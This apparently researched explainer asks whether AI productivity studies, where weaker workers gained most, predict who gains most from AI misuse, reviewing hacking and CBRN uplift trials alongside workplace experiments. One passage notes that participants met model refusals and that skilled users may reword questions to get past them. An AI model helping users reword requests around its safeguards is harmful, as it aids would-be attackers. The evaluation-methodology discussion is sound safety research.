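# What AI productivity gains by skill level say about who benefits from AI misuse

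## What is the inference from workplace gains to misuse?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, help people with ordinary work such as answering customers, drafting reports and writing software. They can also help with hacking and dangerous biology. Several early studies by economists found that AI helps the weakest workers most in ordinary work. AI safety researchers want to know who would gain most from the same help in hazardous work. The workplace studies seem a natural place to start, since they are often larger and much easier to run than experiments in which volunteers attempt something resembling an attack.

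*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 30% among less-skilled and newer customer-support agents, but barely changed it for experienced ones. This raises the question of whether AI would also help an untrained would-be attacker more than a trained one.

Researchers have used this inference to interpret a hacking trial. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run the trial with 157 participants. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI raised the share of novices who completed the easiest of three attack exercises by 18 percentage points, against 5 points for technically trained participants.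 Most of the trial's estimates of this kind were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. The researchers nonetheless suggested that the larger figures for novices might reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies. How much those studies support a difference that the trial could not establish depends on how well the pattern holds for hacking.

### Uplift, baselines and skill gaps

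*Uplift* is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The *baseline* is what the person achieves without AI.

Suppose three people each make a tiered wedding cake, and a judge marks the cakes out of 100. A cake below 80 will not survive the journey to the wedding. One of the three has never baked: a *novice*, meaning a person with little or no training in the task's field. Another bakes every weekend but has never stacked tiers. That is a *partly skilled person*, someone with some relevant training or practice who lacks particular knowledge the task needs. The last is a pastry chef, an *expert*, with advanced training in the field. Here are some invented scores:

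| | Baseline (internet only) | With AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Partly skilled person | 68 | 83 | 15 |
| Expert | 92 | 95 | 3 |

The gap between the novice and the chef shrinks from 62 points to 40. This is a *gap-narrowing effect*, in which AI raises the results of less-skilled people more than those of skilled people. In a *gap-widening effect*, AI raises the results of skilled people more, or harms those of the less skilled. For example, if the AI had suggested a technique that only the chef could carry out, and had given the novice a wrong oven temperature that a chef would have spotted, the chef might have reached 98 while the novice fell to 22.

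The novice's fall to 22 is a negative uplift, which sounds odd. The word "uplift" is still in use, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises it for implying improvement when the effect of AI on a person's performance can be positive, zero or negative.

"Novice" is a more difficult term because researchers define it differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study, run mostly from within Amazon, of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. In the biology part, a "non-subject matter expert" had to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but not a degree in the field. The nuclear part set no minimum. Some of the study's non-experts would therefore count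 as partly skilled in the cake example, so anyone comparing two studies of "novices" should check who the participants were.

### Comparing gains between groups

To measure uplift, researchers usually run a randomised trial. They recruit people and let chance decide who gets AI. Everyone else, the control group, does the same task with the ordinary resources. Because chance made the assignment, the two groups should be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck comes from the AI. (This assumes that the control group does not quietly open a chatbot at home. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and one of them expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the control group cannot easily get hold of the drug.)

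Whether AI helps is one comparison. Whether it helps novices *more* takes two. For each skill group $g$, the uplift is

$$U_g = \text{average result with AI} - \text{average result without AI},$$

and a gap-narrowing effect means that $U_{\text{novice}} - U_{\text{expert}}$ is greater than zero. In the cake example it is 25 − 3 = 22 points. It is not enough to find a significant uplift among novices and no significant uplift among experts, since the two estimates may still lie close together with overlapping margins of error.

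This difference between differences is hard to measure precisely. In a trial split evenly between novices and experts, with half of each group given AI, each group's uplift is estimated from half the participants. If scores are equally spread out in all four subgroups, the margin of error for each group's uplift is √2 times the margin for everyone together. Subtracting one group's uplift from the other's widens the margin by √2 again, to twice the margin on the overall uplift. Because margins shrink only with the square root of the sample size, a trial needs four times as many people to measure the comparison equally well. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Few trials of that size will be large enough for the comparison unless the difference in uplift between the groups is very wide. *Principles and Guidelines* advises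 researchers to name the skill groups they will compare before they collect data, and to calculate whether the trial is large enough to compare them.

Another limitation is that these trials randomize access to AI but not expertise. Experts and novices also differ in age, confidence and familiarity with chatbots, and any of these could cause a difference in uplift. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, because that person would not know how to use the tool, but thought the same novice might succeed after six months of learning it. If a trial sorts participants only by skill in the field, researchers can mistake the effect of skill with AI for the effect of skill in the field.

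### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from the workplace to misuse runs like this:

1. AI helps less-skilled workers most.
2. The cause is general, and not peculiar to the jobs in which researchers found the effect.
3. Hazardous tasks share the features that matter.
4. Researchers measure the gain in a way that bears on harm.
5. Therefore novices gain most from AI in misuse.

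Premise 1 generalises about workplace studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list experiments in professional writing, programming, law exams and management consulting in which weaker performers also accounted for most of the improvement. The premise would be false if, at least half the time, studies of similar quality in other jobs found that the strongest workers gained most. Some studies did find this, so the premise is at best true of certain kinds of work, and the inference to misuse depends on whether hazardous work is one of them.

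The claim of a general cause could be false even if every workplace study agreed. The support agents' assistant watched each customer chat and suggested replies in real time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it may have spread the best agents' habits to the rest. They found suggestive evidence that low-skill agents began to write more like high-skill ones. If that is the explanation, the effect requires examples of good work for the AI to learn from and a way to pass on what it learned while people are working. A call centre has both, but a general chatbot advising on a task that few people have documented may have neither. As *Principles and Guidelines* warns, a single study informs us about one combination of people, task and AI system, not about AI in general.

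A support agent and the AI both work in text, and the customer soon reports whether the problem has gone away. Much hazardous work lacks these features. Someone growing cells has to work with their hands and may not see a mistake for days. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats the interaction between AI, person and equipment as a likely place for real uplift to break down. Premise 3 would be false if the hard part of a hazardous task were know-how that written advice does not convey, or if only a trained person could tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. AI developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, an obstacle that call-centre agents don't face. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals. If experts are better at rewording a question or doing without the answer, refusals would hold novices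 back more.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. An agent who resolves 30% more problems in an hour has produced 30% more of what the employer wants. An attacker who gets 30% further through a chain of steps and then stops has produced no attack. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without AI. A rise in average scores is compatible with no rise at all in completed attacks, and if that is what the studies are picking up, the premise is false. (It isn't worthless information. Aguirre and colleagues think the early gains gave novices some foundational skill and some motivation to carry on, and a persistent attacker is worse than one who gives up.)

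Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the less-skilled workers in these studies have usually been hired for the job or already work in the profession, so they aren't complete novices. A new support agent knows the language, the product and roughly what a good answer looks like, and so is closer to the weekend baker in the cake example than to the person who has never baked. Taken at face value, then, the workplace evidence may suggest that AI helps partly skilled attackers more than novices. Extending the evidence to novices requires assuming that the trend continues downwards, so that people with even less skill gain even more. Gupta and colleagues assume the opposite. They excluded people with no technical training from most of their study on the ground that such people could not turn a model's instructions into action. If they are right, uplift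 rises and then falls as skill increases.

Any of these failures would remove a reason to believe the conclusion without showing that experts gain most. Trials in the hazardous fields can measure directly who gains most, and a good trial should outweigh any analogy with call centres. People still use the analogy because those trials are scarce and mostly small, and because each one tests particular models that newer ones soon replace.

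### Three questions that look like one

"Who benefits most from AI misuse?" can mean at least three things, and the cake table gives each a different answer.

*Who improves most?* The novice, by 25 points. This is the question that the workplace studies address.

*Who ends up most capable?* The chef still does, at 95, since a gap can narrow a great deal without closing. Novices with AI can overtake experts without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on a set of computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But those experts also had only the internet. The result shows that AI can replace a good deal of training on such problems. It doesn't show who would do best if everyone had AI, which matters because skilled attackers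 can use a chatbot as easily as anyone else.

If only successful cakes add to the danger, the weekend baker's improvement adds the most. The novice gains 25 points but the cake still collapses, and the chef gains 3 points on a cake that was already good enough, while the baker's 15 points turn a failed cake into a successful one. The answer depends on these numbers, and also on how many people there are at each skill level, how many of them would ever attempt misuse, and how much damage each could do.

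People who worry about AI misuse often move from one of these questions to another without noticing. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a growing gap between skill and ability, two words that meant the same thing for most of human history. The distinction is helpful because a novice can gain an ability without the skill, and victims are harmed by what attackers are able to do. Still, a person's ability may increase greatly and remain well short of what a working attack requires.

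The answers can also differ by type of AI. Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, described the tools of autumn 2023 and separated scientifically naive users from knowledgeable ones. Chatbots made it easier for naive users to gather information about existing threats. Knowledgeable users had little need of that, but they could use biological design tools, specialised programs that predict or engineer biological molecules, which were still too difficult for beginners. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but the distinction remains useful because the novice in that account might gain more general understanding than the expert, while the expert gained access to something more dangerous.

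### Whom to test, and what to treat as a warning

The choice between these answers has practical consequences, starting with recruitment. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they choose stand-ins, and their choice reflects a view about who gains. Gupta and colleagues, who are unusually open about their choice, excluded people of medium and high skill for three reasons. In their view, such people can already plan or carry out an attack, including them would inflate the measured uplift, and most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model *newly* enables someone who was not a threat before.

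The last reason is fair, given the study's question. The claim that including skilled people would inflate the measured uplift looks mistaken. In a randomised trial, skilled people would be in both the AI and non-AI groups, so their existing ability would cancel out. If they really had little left to gain, including them would lower the average uplift. Saying that people of medium skill already have what they need assumes that they don't lack some particular piece of knowledge that AI could supply. A study that recruits only people below a skill ceiling can show that beginners gain from AI, but not that they gain the most.

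If a trial finds that novices do no better with AI, how reassuring that is also depends on who gains first. If novices do, the result is good news about everyone. If partly skilled people gain earlier, because they know what to ask and can act on the reply, the trial has tested the wrong people, and any warning from novice uplift will come late. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. To do that properly for a trial with human participants, a developer must first decide whose improvement matters.

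## Where did less-skilled workers gain most?

Researchers have found that AI narrows the gap between less-skilled and more-skilled workers in customer support, professional writing, management consulting and programming. Most of the data come from 2020 to 2023, and AI companies have replaced the models involved many times since, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. The reasons for the gains may still hold, but they differ by job. Support agents seem to have picked up good habits from their AI assistant, while in the writing experiment the chatbot did most of the work.

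### Passing on the best workers' habits

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a software company, mostly from offices in the Philippines. The AI assistant in the study used a version of OpenAI's GPT that its developer had trained further on customer chats. The developer labelled each chat by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. This training pushed the assistant towards replies like those of the best agents.

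Apart from a small pilot, the company didn't decide by lottery who got the assistant. It introduced the tool in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Every agent first needed a three-hour training session, only two people gave the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team at once, because customers would have had to wait. Agents on the same team therefore got the assistant in different months, and the researchers used the differences in timing to estimate its effect:

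$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for how good the agent usually is. $X_{it}$ is the agent's time in the job, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $AI_{it}$ changes from 0 to 1 when the agent gets the assistant, so $\beta$ measures the gain, which was 0.30 extra problems per hour, or 15%.

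This comparison works only if agents with the assistant would otherwise have followed the same path as agents still waiting for it. There is some doubt about that because managers chose who went first, and agents who eventually got the assistant had been solving 2.0 problems an hour before they got it, against 1.7 among those who never did. But when the researchers used the date an agent's *team* first got the assistant, which one agent's performance could hardly have influenced, the estimate rose to 0.55. The 22 agents chosen by lottery in the pilot also improved by about as much as the main sample. Managers' choices therefore don't seem to explain the gain.

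Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, then split them into fifths. The bottom fifth solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The top fifth solved no more per hour than before, and both their share of problems solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the suggestions distracted the best agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Less experienced agents also gained more, even among agents of equal skill. Agents in their first month gained most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

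Several findings fit the idea that the tool spread the top agents' practices. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between low-skill and high-skill agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the low-skill agents changed their writing more. The rise isn't trivial, since the average high-skill agent's own chats from before and after the tool arrived score only 0.67. Agents also seem to have learned something lasting. When the tool crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, though this was true mainly of those who had followed its suggestions closely. The crash estimates are noisy because crashes were rare, and the change in writing could partly reflect a change in what customers asked about.

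The results on rare problems are more useful for thinking about misuse. The assistant shortened chats about payroll and account access, the most common topics, by about 10%, compared with 14% for moderately rare topics and 11% for the rarest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this pattern to what agents already knew and what the training data covered. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so AI can add little. The assistant had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from, so it helped less with those. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which its training data covered but agents didn't know how to solve.

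The researchers then separated the two effects by comparing topics that were equally common overall but that a particular agent had met more or less often. The gain now fell steadily with the agent's experience of a problem, from chats that were 15% shorter on the problems an agent had met least to 10% shorter on those the agent had met most. By this measure, being "less skilled" is partly a matter of how often a person has met a particular problem. Someone who has answered payroll questions for years may still be a beginner at setting up wage deductions for child support. This person resembles the partly skilled person who lacks one piece of knowledge, which gives some reason to think that such people can gain a lot. The smaller gain on the rarest topics supports the earlier doubt about hazardous tasks that few people have documented.

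### Letting the chatbot write

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), randomly assigned access to ChatGPT. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and gave each two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

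People with access to ChatGPT finished 11 minutes faster than the control group, which averaged 27 minutes, and their grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The measure of skill was the grade on the first task, when nobody was supposed to be using AI. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. Among people offered ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. Participants with low first grades gained one or two points and saved about ten minutes. Participants with high first grades saved about as much time but their grades didn't change, though someone who already has a 6 out of 7 has little room to improve.

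Hardly anyone put much work into using the chatbot. A third of those offered ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited, but most of them were active for no more than two minutes after pasting in the text, and those who worked longer got no better grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used the chatbot scored no higher than the chatbot alone. If nearly everyone submits the same chatbot's work, the quality of their work will differ less, whatever their own skill. Weak writers gained more than strong ones because ChatGPT's writing was a bigger improvement on their own.

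This explanation differs from the one for the support agents, who on average followed 38% of the suggestions and wrote the rest themselves. It applies to misuse where the AI's output is the finished product, as a fraudulent email might be, but much less to misuse where a person has to act on the output and fix what goes wrong. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because the instructions fitted into a short prompt and a good answer needed neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company.

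### When the AI gives a wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (final version 2026), reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment has become the usual example of AI helping weaker workers even within an elite profession. It is also the best early evidence of how quickly that help can turn into harm. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use "jagged frontier" to mean that AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

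According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, each consultant first did a task that measured skill and then one of two experimental tasks. The researchers chose one that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, could do, and designed the other so that GPT-4 would make a mistake in its analysis. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

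On the task within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work as clearly better. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task gained more than those in the upper half. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement at about 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. A summary by Business Data Solutions, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives 31% and 11%. The exact sizes are uncertain, but by either estimate the lower half gained more than twice as much.

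The other task was a question about brand strategy that had a right answer. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% found it, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to prompting. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed something important in a set of interviews, and consultants tended to trust its analysis and reach the wrong conclusion. The training may have made consultants more confident in the tool without making them better at checking its output.

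These consultants were highly educated people at a selective firm, doing their own kind of work, and most of them could have answered correctly unaided. Many still failed at *error detection*, which is noticing that an AI's advice is wrong before acting on it. The accuracy figures pool all the consultants, so we can't tell from them whether the lower half accepted the mistake more often than the upper half. They do show that AI narrowing the skill gap on one task is poor evidence about its effect on another task that looks similar. If Dell'Acqua and colleagues had run only the first task, AI would have looked like a reliable aid to consulting. Business Data Solutions reports that graders found the AI users' answers more coherent even when they were wrong, so users couldn't have relied on the quality of the writing to warn them of errors.

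### Programmers

For programming, the early evidence is clearer about the average gain than about who got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), who asked software engineers to write a small web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished about twice as quickly. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) lists the experiment among studies in which most of the gains went to people of low or middling productivity. But a web server is a standard exercise with many published examples, and one such task can't represent the range of work programmers do.

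Cui and colleagues studied conditions closer to everyday work, in field experiments with a total of 4,867 software developers at three firms. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, and less experienced developers gained more. Experience is easier to record than skill, but it isn't the same thing. Some junior developers may be highly skilled, and junior developers may have gained more simply because they were more willing to try a new tool.

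The pattern also holds for AI other than chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of taxi drivers in which an older kind of AI suggested routes where customers were likely to be waiting. It cut the time drivers spent searching by 5%, and the least skilled drivers gained most, presumably because the AI's suggestions matched what good drivers already knew.

In their 2026 survey of the literature, Cruces and colleagues name eight studies in which people with low performance or little experience gained more from AI, including studies of support, writing, consulting and programming, and four in which abler or more experienced people gained more. This count supports the premise that AI usually helps the weakest workers most, but only modestly. It is also much weaker evidence than a meta-analysis, in which researchers search systematically for every study and pool the results. The studies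 differ in task, AI tool and how they define skill, and those with neat results may have been easier to publish.

### Does AI narrow gaps between people with different education?

Nearly all of the studies in which weaker workers gained most compared people within one firm or occupation. Comparing people with different amounts of schooling covers a wider range of skill and is a better guide to what might happen with novices. Two experiments did this, and their results appear to conflict.

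Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment in Argentina in late 2025, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The low-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course or degree, and everyone with more education was in the high-education group. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, and had to identify the problem from a short report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant inside the web page, built on GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model.

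Without AI, the high-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the low-education group. The assistant raised the low-education group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the high-education group's by 0.834, a statistically significant difference that shrank the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. The low-education group with AI also scored well above the high-education group without it. Cruces and colleagues checked whether scores had piled up at the top of the scale, which would have narrowed the gap artificially. They found that only about 13% of the low-education AI users and 21% of the high-education ones came close to full marks.

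The participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The low-education participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, but still trailed the high-education participants who had used it, by 0.200. Access to AI had closed most of the gap in the finished emails but much less of the gap in these later answers. In the chat logs, Cruces and colleagues found that both groups sent about three messages on average, but the better-educated gave the assistant more detailed instructions, while the less-educated were ten percentage points more likely to paste its text in whole.

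Haslberger and colleagues ran the British experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 people of working age. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Everyone did three tasks: tidying up a rude and misspelled workplace email, judging which of two essays on basic income was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. ChatGPT improved the average score on all three, but it helped graduates and non-graduates about equally. On the difficult text, where graduates had their largest advantage, access to ChatGPT raised graduates' scores by 1.35 points on a five-point scale and non-graduates' by 1.32.

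Haslberger and colleagues conclude that AI narrows gaps within occupations but not between educational groups, though both claims are weaker than they sound.

The finding that gaps narrowed within occupations depends on using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. This measure can fall even as people move further apart, if the average rises faster than the spread. That happened in the whole sample on the difficult text, where ChatGPT raised the average from 2.0 to 3.4 and the standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.6. The standard deviation grew by more than half, but it fell slightly relative to the average, from 50% to 46%. The same must be true within most of the occupational groups, where the percentages were similar. Part of the extra spread arose because between a quarter and a third of the people encouraged to use ChatGPT didn't, so their group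 mixed users with non-users. On the essay task, the spread grew even relative to the average.

The experiment was too small to show whether participants without a degree gained more from ChatGPT than graduates did. Only 213 participants had no degree, and about half of them were in the ChatGPT group. On the difficult text, graduates without AI outscored non-graduates without AI by 0.26 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains ranges from 0.36 points in favor of non-graduates, which would eliminate the graduates' lead, to 0.42 points in favor of graduates. For the email and the essays, the margin of error also includes a complete closing of the gap. The British result is therefore compatible both with AI closing three-quarters of the education gap, as it did in Argentina, and with AI widening it.

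The two experiments also differed in ways that could have produced different results even with unlimited participants:

- **The gap to be closed.** Cruces and colleagues designed their task to be hard for the low-education group but possible without AI. They point out that in the British study education made no difference to performance without AI. (In the 2023 draft it made a small one, which reached even a weak level of statistical significance only on the difficult text.) AI can't close a gap that is barely there.
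- **The people.** Haslberger and colleagues recruited only people who already had a ChatGPT account, at a time when fewer than one in six of those asked had one. About 79% of the sample had a degree. A Briton without a degree who had signed up for ChatGPT by the spring of 2023 was probably more curious about technology than most, and perhaps more like a graduate.
- **The tool.** In Argentina the assistant sat beside the task, had already received the report and came with a tutorial. In Britain participants had to open ChatGPT themselves and give it the text, and about 70% of them were on a mobile device. The Argentine design removed much of the skill involved in using AI, which probably helped the less-educated more. The model was also two years newer.

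The small gap and the small number of non-graduates seem enough to explain the British result, so it does little to undermine the Argentine one. But the set-up matters for misuse, because a would-be attacker has to find a suitable model, describe the problem and supply the background without an experimenter's help.

Age made a clearer difference in Britain than education did. Without AI, people over 50 were 0.16 points behind people under 36 on the difficult text. In the group encouraged to use ChatGPT, they were 0.66 points behind, partly because only half of them reported using it for that task, compared with 81% of the younger group. AI can create a gap between people who were about equally good at a task because some of them don't use it.

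### Who counted as less skilled?

"Less skilled" meant something different in almost every study, and none of the people it described had wandered in off the street.

| Study | Who counted as less skilled | How they came to be in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The lowest-ranked fifth of agents, or the newest | The company or a contractor had hired them |
| Noy and Zhang | Professionals with a low grade on the first task | They had a degree and experience in the occupation |
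| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | The lower half on a consulting task | Boston Consulting Group had hired them |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers with less experience | They worked as developers |
| Cruces and colleagues | Adults with less than half of a further course or degree | They belonged to a survey panel and finished the task |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Adults without a degree | They belonged to a survey panel and had a ChatGPT account |

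The Argentine participants are the closest to novices, because no employer had picked them for the task. But 78% of the low-education group had jobs, and 68% had used AI before. Only a quarter of those working without AI said the task was nothing like their job or anything they had faced before. Participants also needed a computer and enough patience to finish, and about a third of the eligible people who started dropped out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people with little schooling doing a somewhat familiar kind of office task than about people attempting something entirely new to them.

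The tasks were short. The Argentine experiment took 21 minutes on average, Noy and Zhang's tasks took half an hour at most, and a typical support chat took about 40 minutes. Workers could not stay stuck for long, and no mistake could ruin weeks of earlier work. The tasks were also well documented. The Argentine task included all the information participants needed, the support assistant could link to the company's manuals, and language models can learn from the many press releases and polite emails on the internet.

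People in these studies also had a financial incentive to do the work well, and they didn't have to hide what they were doing. Support agents earned roughly 20 to 40% of their pay in performance bonuses. Noy and Zhang offered up to $14 for quality on top of a $10 fee. In Argentina, the top prize for about 20 minutes' work was worth more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage.

Noy and Zhang's follow-up surveys suggest how useful ChatGPT is in less favourable conditions. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the people who had been offered ChatGPT had used it in their jobs during the past week, against 18% of the control group. Users rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge of products and customers that their writing depended on.

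All of these studies also gave skilled and less-skilled people the same task. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, a newsletter post on the economics of AI, Lichtinger objects that we can't learn much from such experiments about juniors and seniors who normally do different work. A senior consultant spends little time on the exercises a junior one is given, and might use AI for something the junior would never attempt. The same may be true of attackers. A trial that gives a novice and an expert the same exercise can measure how much AI narrows the gap between them on that exercise, but not what the expert would otherwise have chosen to do with AI.

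## Where did more-skilled people gain more?

AI has also widened skill gaps. The clearest case comes from Kenya, where Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) reports that the weaker businesses earned less because of it. Studies of student debaters and programmers also found larger gains among the more skilled, though each study has a serious weakness. The most famous result of this kind came from a paper on materials scientists that MIT has since disowned.

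### Business advice in Kenya

Otis and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of businesses such as fast-food restaurants, poultry farms and computer shops. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. A randomly chosen half got a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to fit its advice to local conditions, for example by suggesting savings clubs rather than venture capital to an owner who needed money. It usually gave three to five practical suggestions per question. The other half got a written guide to running a business. The guide worked as a placebo, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing later changes to the business.

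The owners reported their profits and revenue in three surveys before the adviser arrived and four afterwards, over about two months. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Otis and colleagues then split the owners by whether their businesses had done better or worse than the median beforehand, a comparison they had registered in advance.

| Earlier performance | Effect of AI on performance, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Rough change in profits or revenue |
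| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% higher |

The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10%, and its abstract says only that stronger owners "may have benefited". That caution is right, because the gain among stronger owners was not statistically significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. The loss among weaker owners and the difference between the groups were still significant. We can therefore be fairly confident that the adviser widened the gap, but less confident that it made anyone better off. This matters for misuse because an AI that widens a gap by misleading weaker users doesn't necessarily make stronger ones more dangerous.

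To find out why the weaker owners lost money, Otis and colleagues compared the owners' messages, the AI's replies and the owners' descriptions of recent changes to their businesses. They ruled out several explanations. The median weaker owner sent nine messages, about as many as the median stronger owner. Both groups asked about the same subjects and got similar advice. The researchers also trained a statistical model to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

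Stronger and weaker owners differed in which advice they acted on. The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions and could carry out only a few. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, especially cutting prices and buying advertising. Among weaker owners, about 51% of those with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing their recent changes, compared with 39% of those without it. A price cut loses money unless it attracts enough new customers, and an advertisement costs money whether or not anyone responds. Stronger owners chose changes that suited their business. One found another source of power during blackouts, and the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories.

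This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the experiment's main result. The researchers didn't randomly assign owners to cut their prices, so they can't show that the price cuts caused the losses. They have also changed their minds about the cause. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners had done badly because they asked for help with harder problems, but their later analysis of the questions contradicts this. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers name the owner's judgement as the key factor, but they inferred it from which owners did well and never tested it. Stronger owners may also have had more cash, better locations or more loyal customers, any of which could make the same advice work.

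### Arguing aloud

Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, ran a debating competition for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. Everyone first debated without AI. Half then had 20 minutes of training with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and could use it for the remaining debates, while the rest could use only the ordinary internet. Students had 45 minutes to prepare for three debates on questions such as whether the state should control rents. In each debate they spoke for three minutes, then had two more to answer their opponent and conclude. Three experienced judges who knew nothing about the experiment marked each recording out of 50.

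ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.15 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Roldán-Monés then compared students by ability, using merit scholarships as a measure. After adjustment for first-round scores and background, scholarship students scored 33.8 with ChatGPT and 30.2 without it, while other students scored 31.0 and 30.5. But only about 21 students had scholarships, about nine of them in the ChatGPT group, so a few unusually good speakers could have produced much of the difference among scholarship students.

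The other comparison is more reliable because it divides the whole sample by score in the first debate. ChatGPT raised the top half's later scores by 2.4 points and did not raise the bottom half's. Roldán-Monés reports the top half's gain as 0.47 standard deviations in one place and 0.8 in another. Dividing 2.4 by the standard deviation of scores in the main analysis gives about 0.5, which is still large.

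The judges' marks suggest where the gains came from. Scholarship students improved in four of the five categories, including the credibility of their evidence and their ability to refute an opponent. Other students improved significantly only in the clarity of their position, and their marks for credible evidence fell slightly, but not significantly. Roldán-Monés thinks that better students got more useful material out of ChatGPT and were better at discarding the rest. Students would also have found it hard to use ChatGPT's answers unchanged in a live rebuttal, whereas many of the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study submitted its writing almost unchanged.

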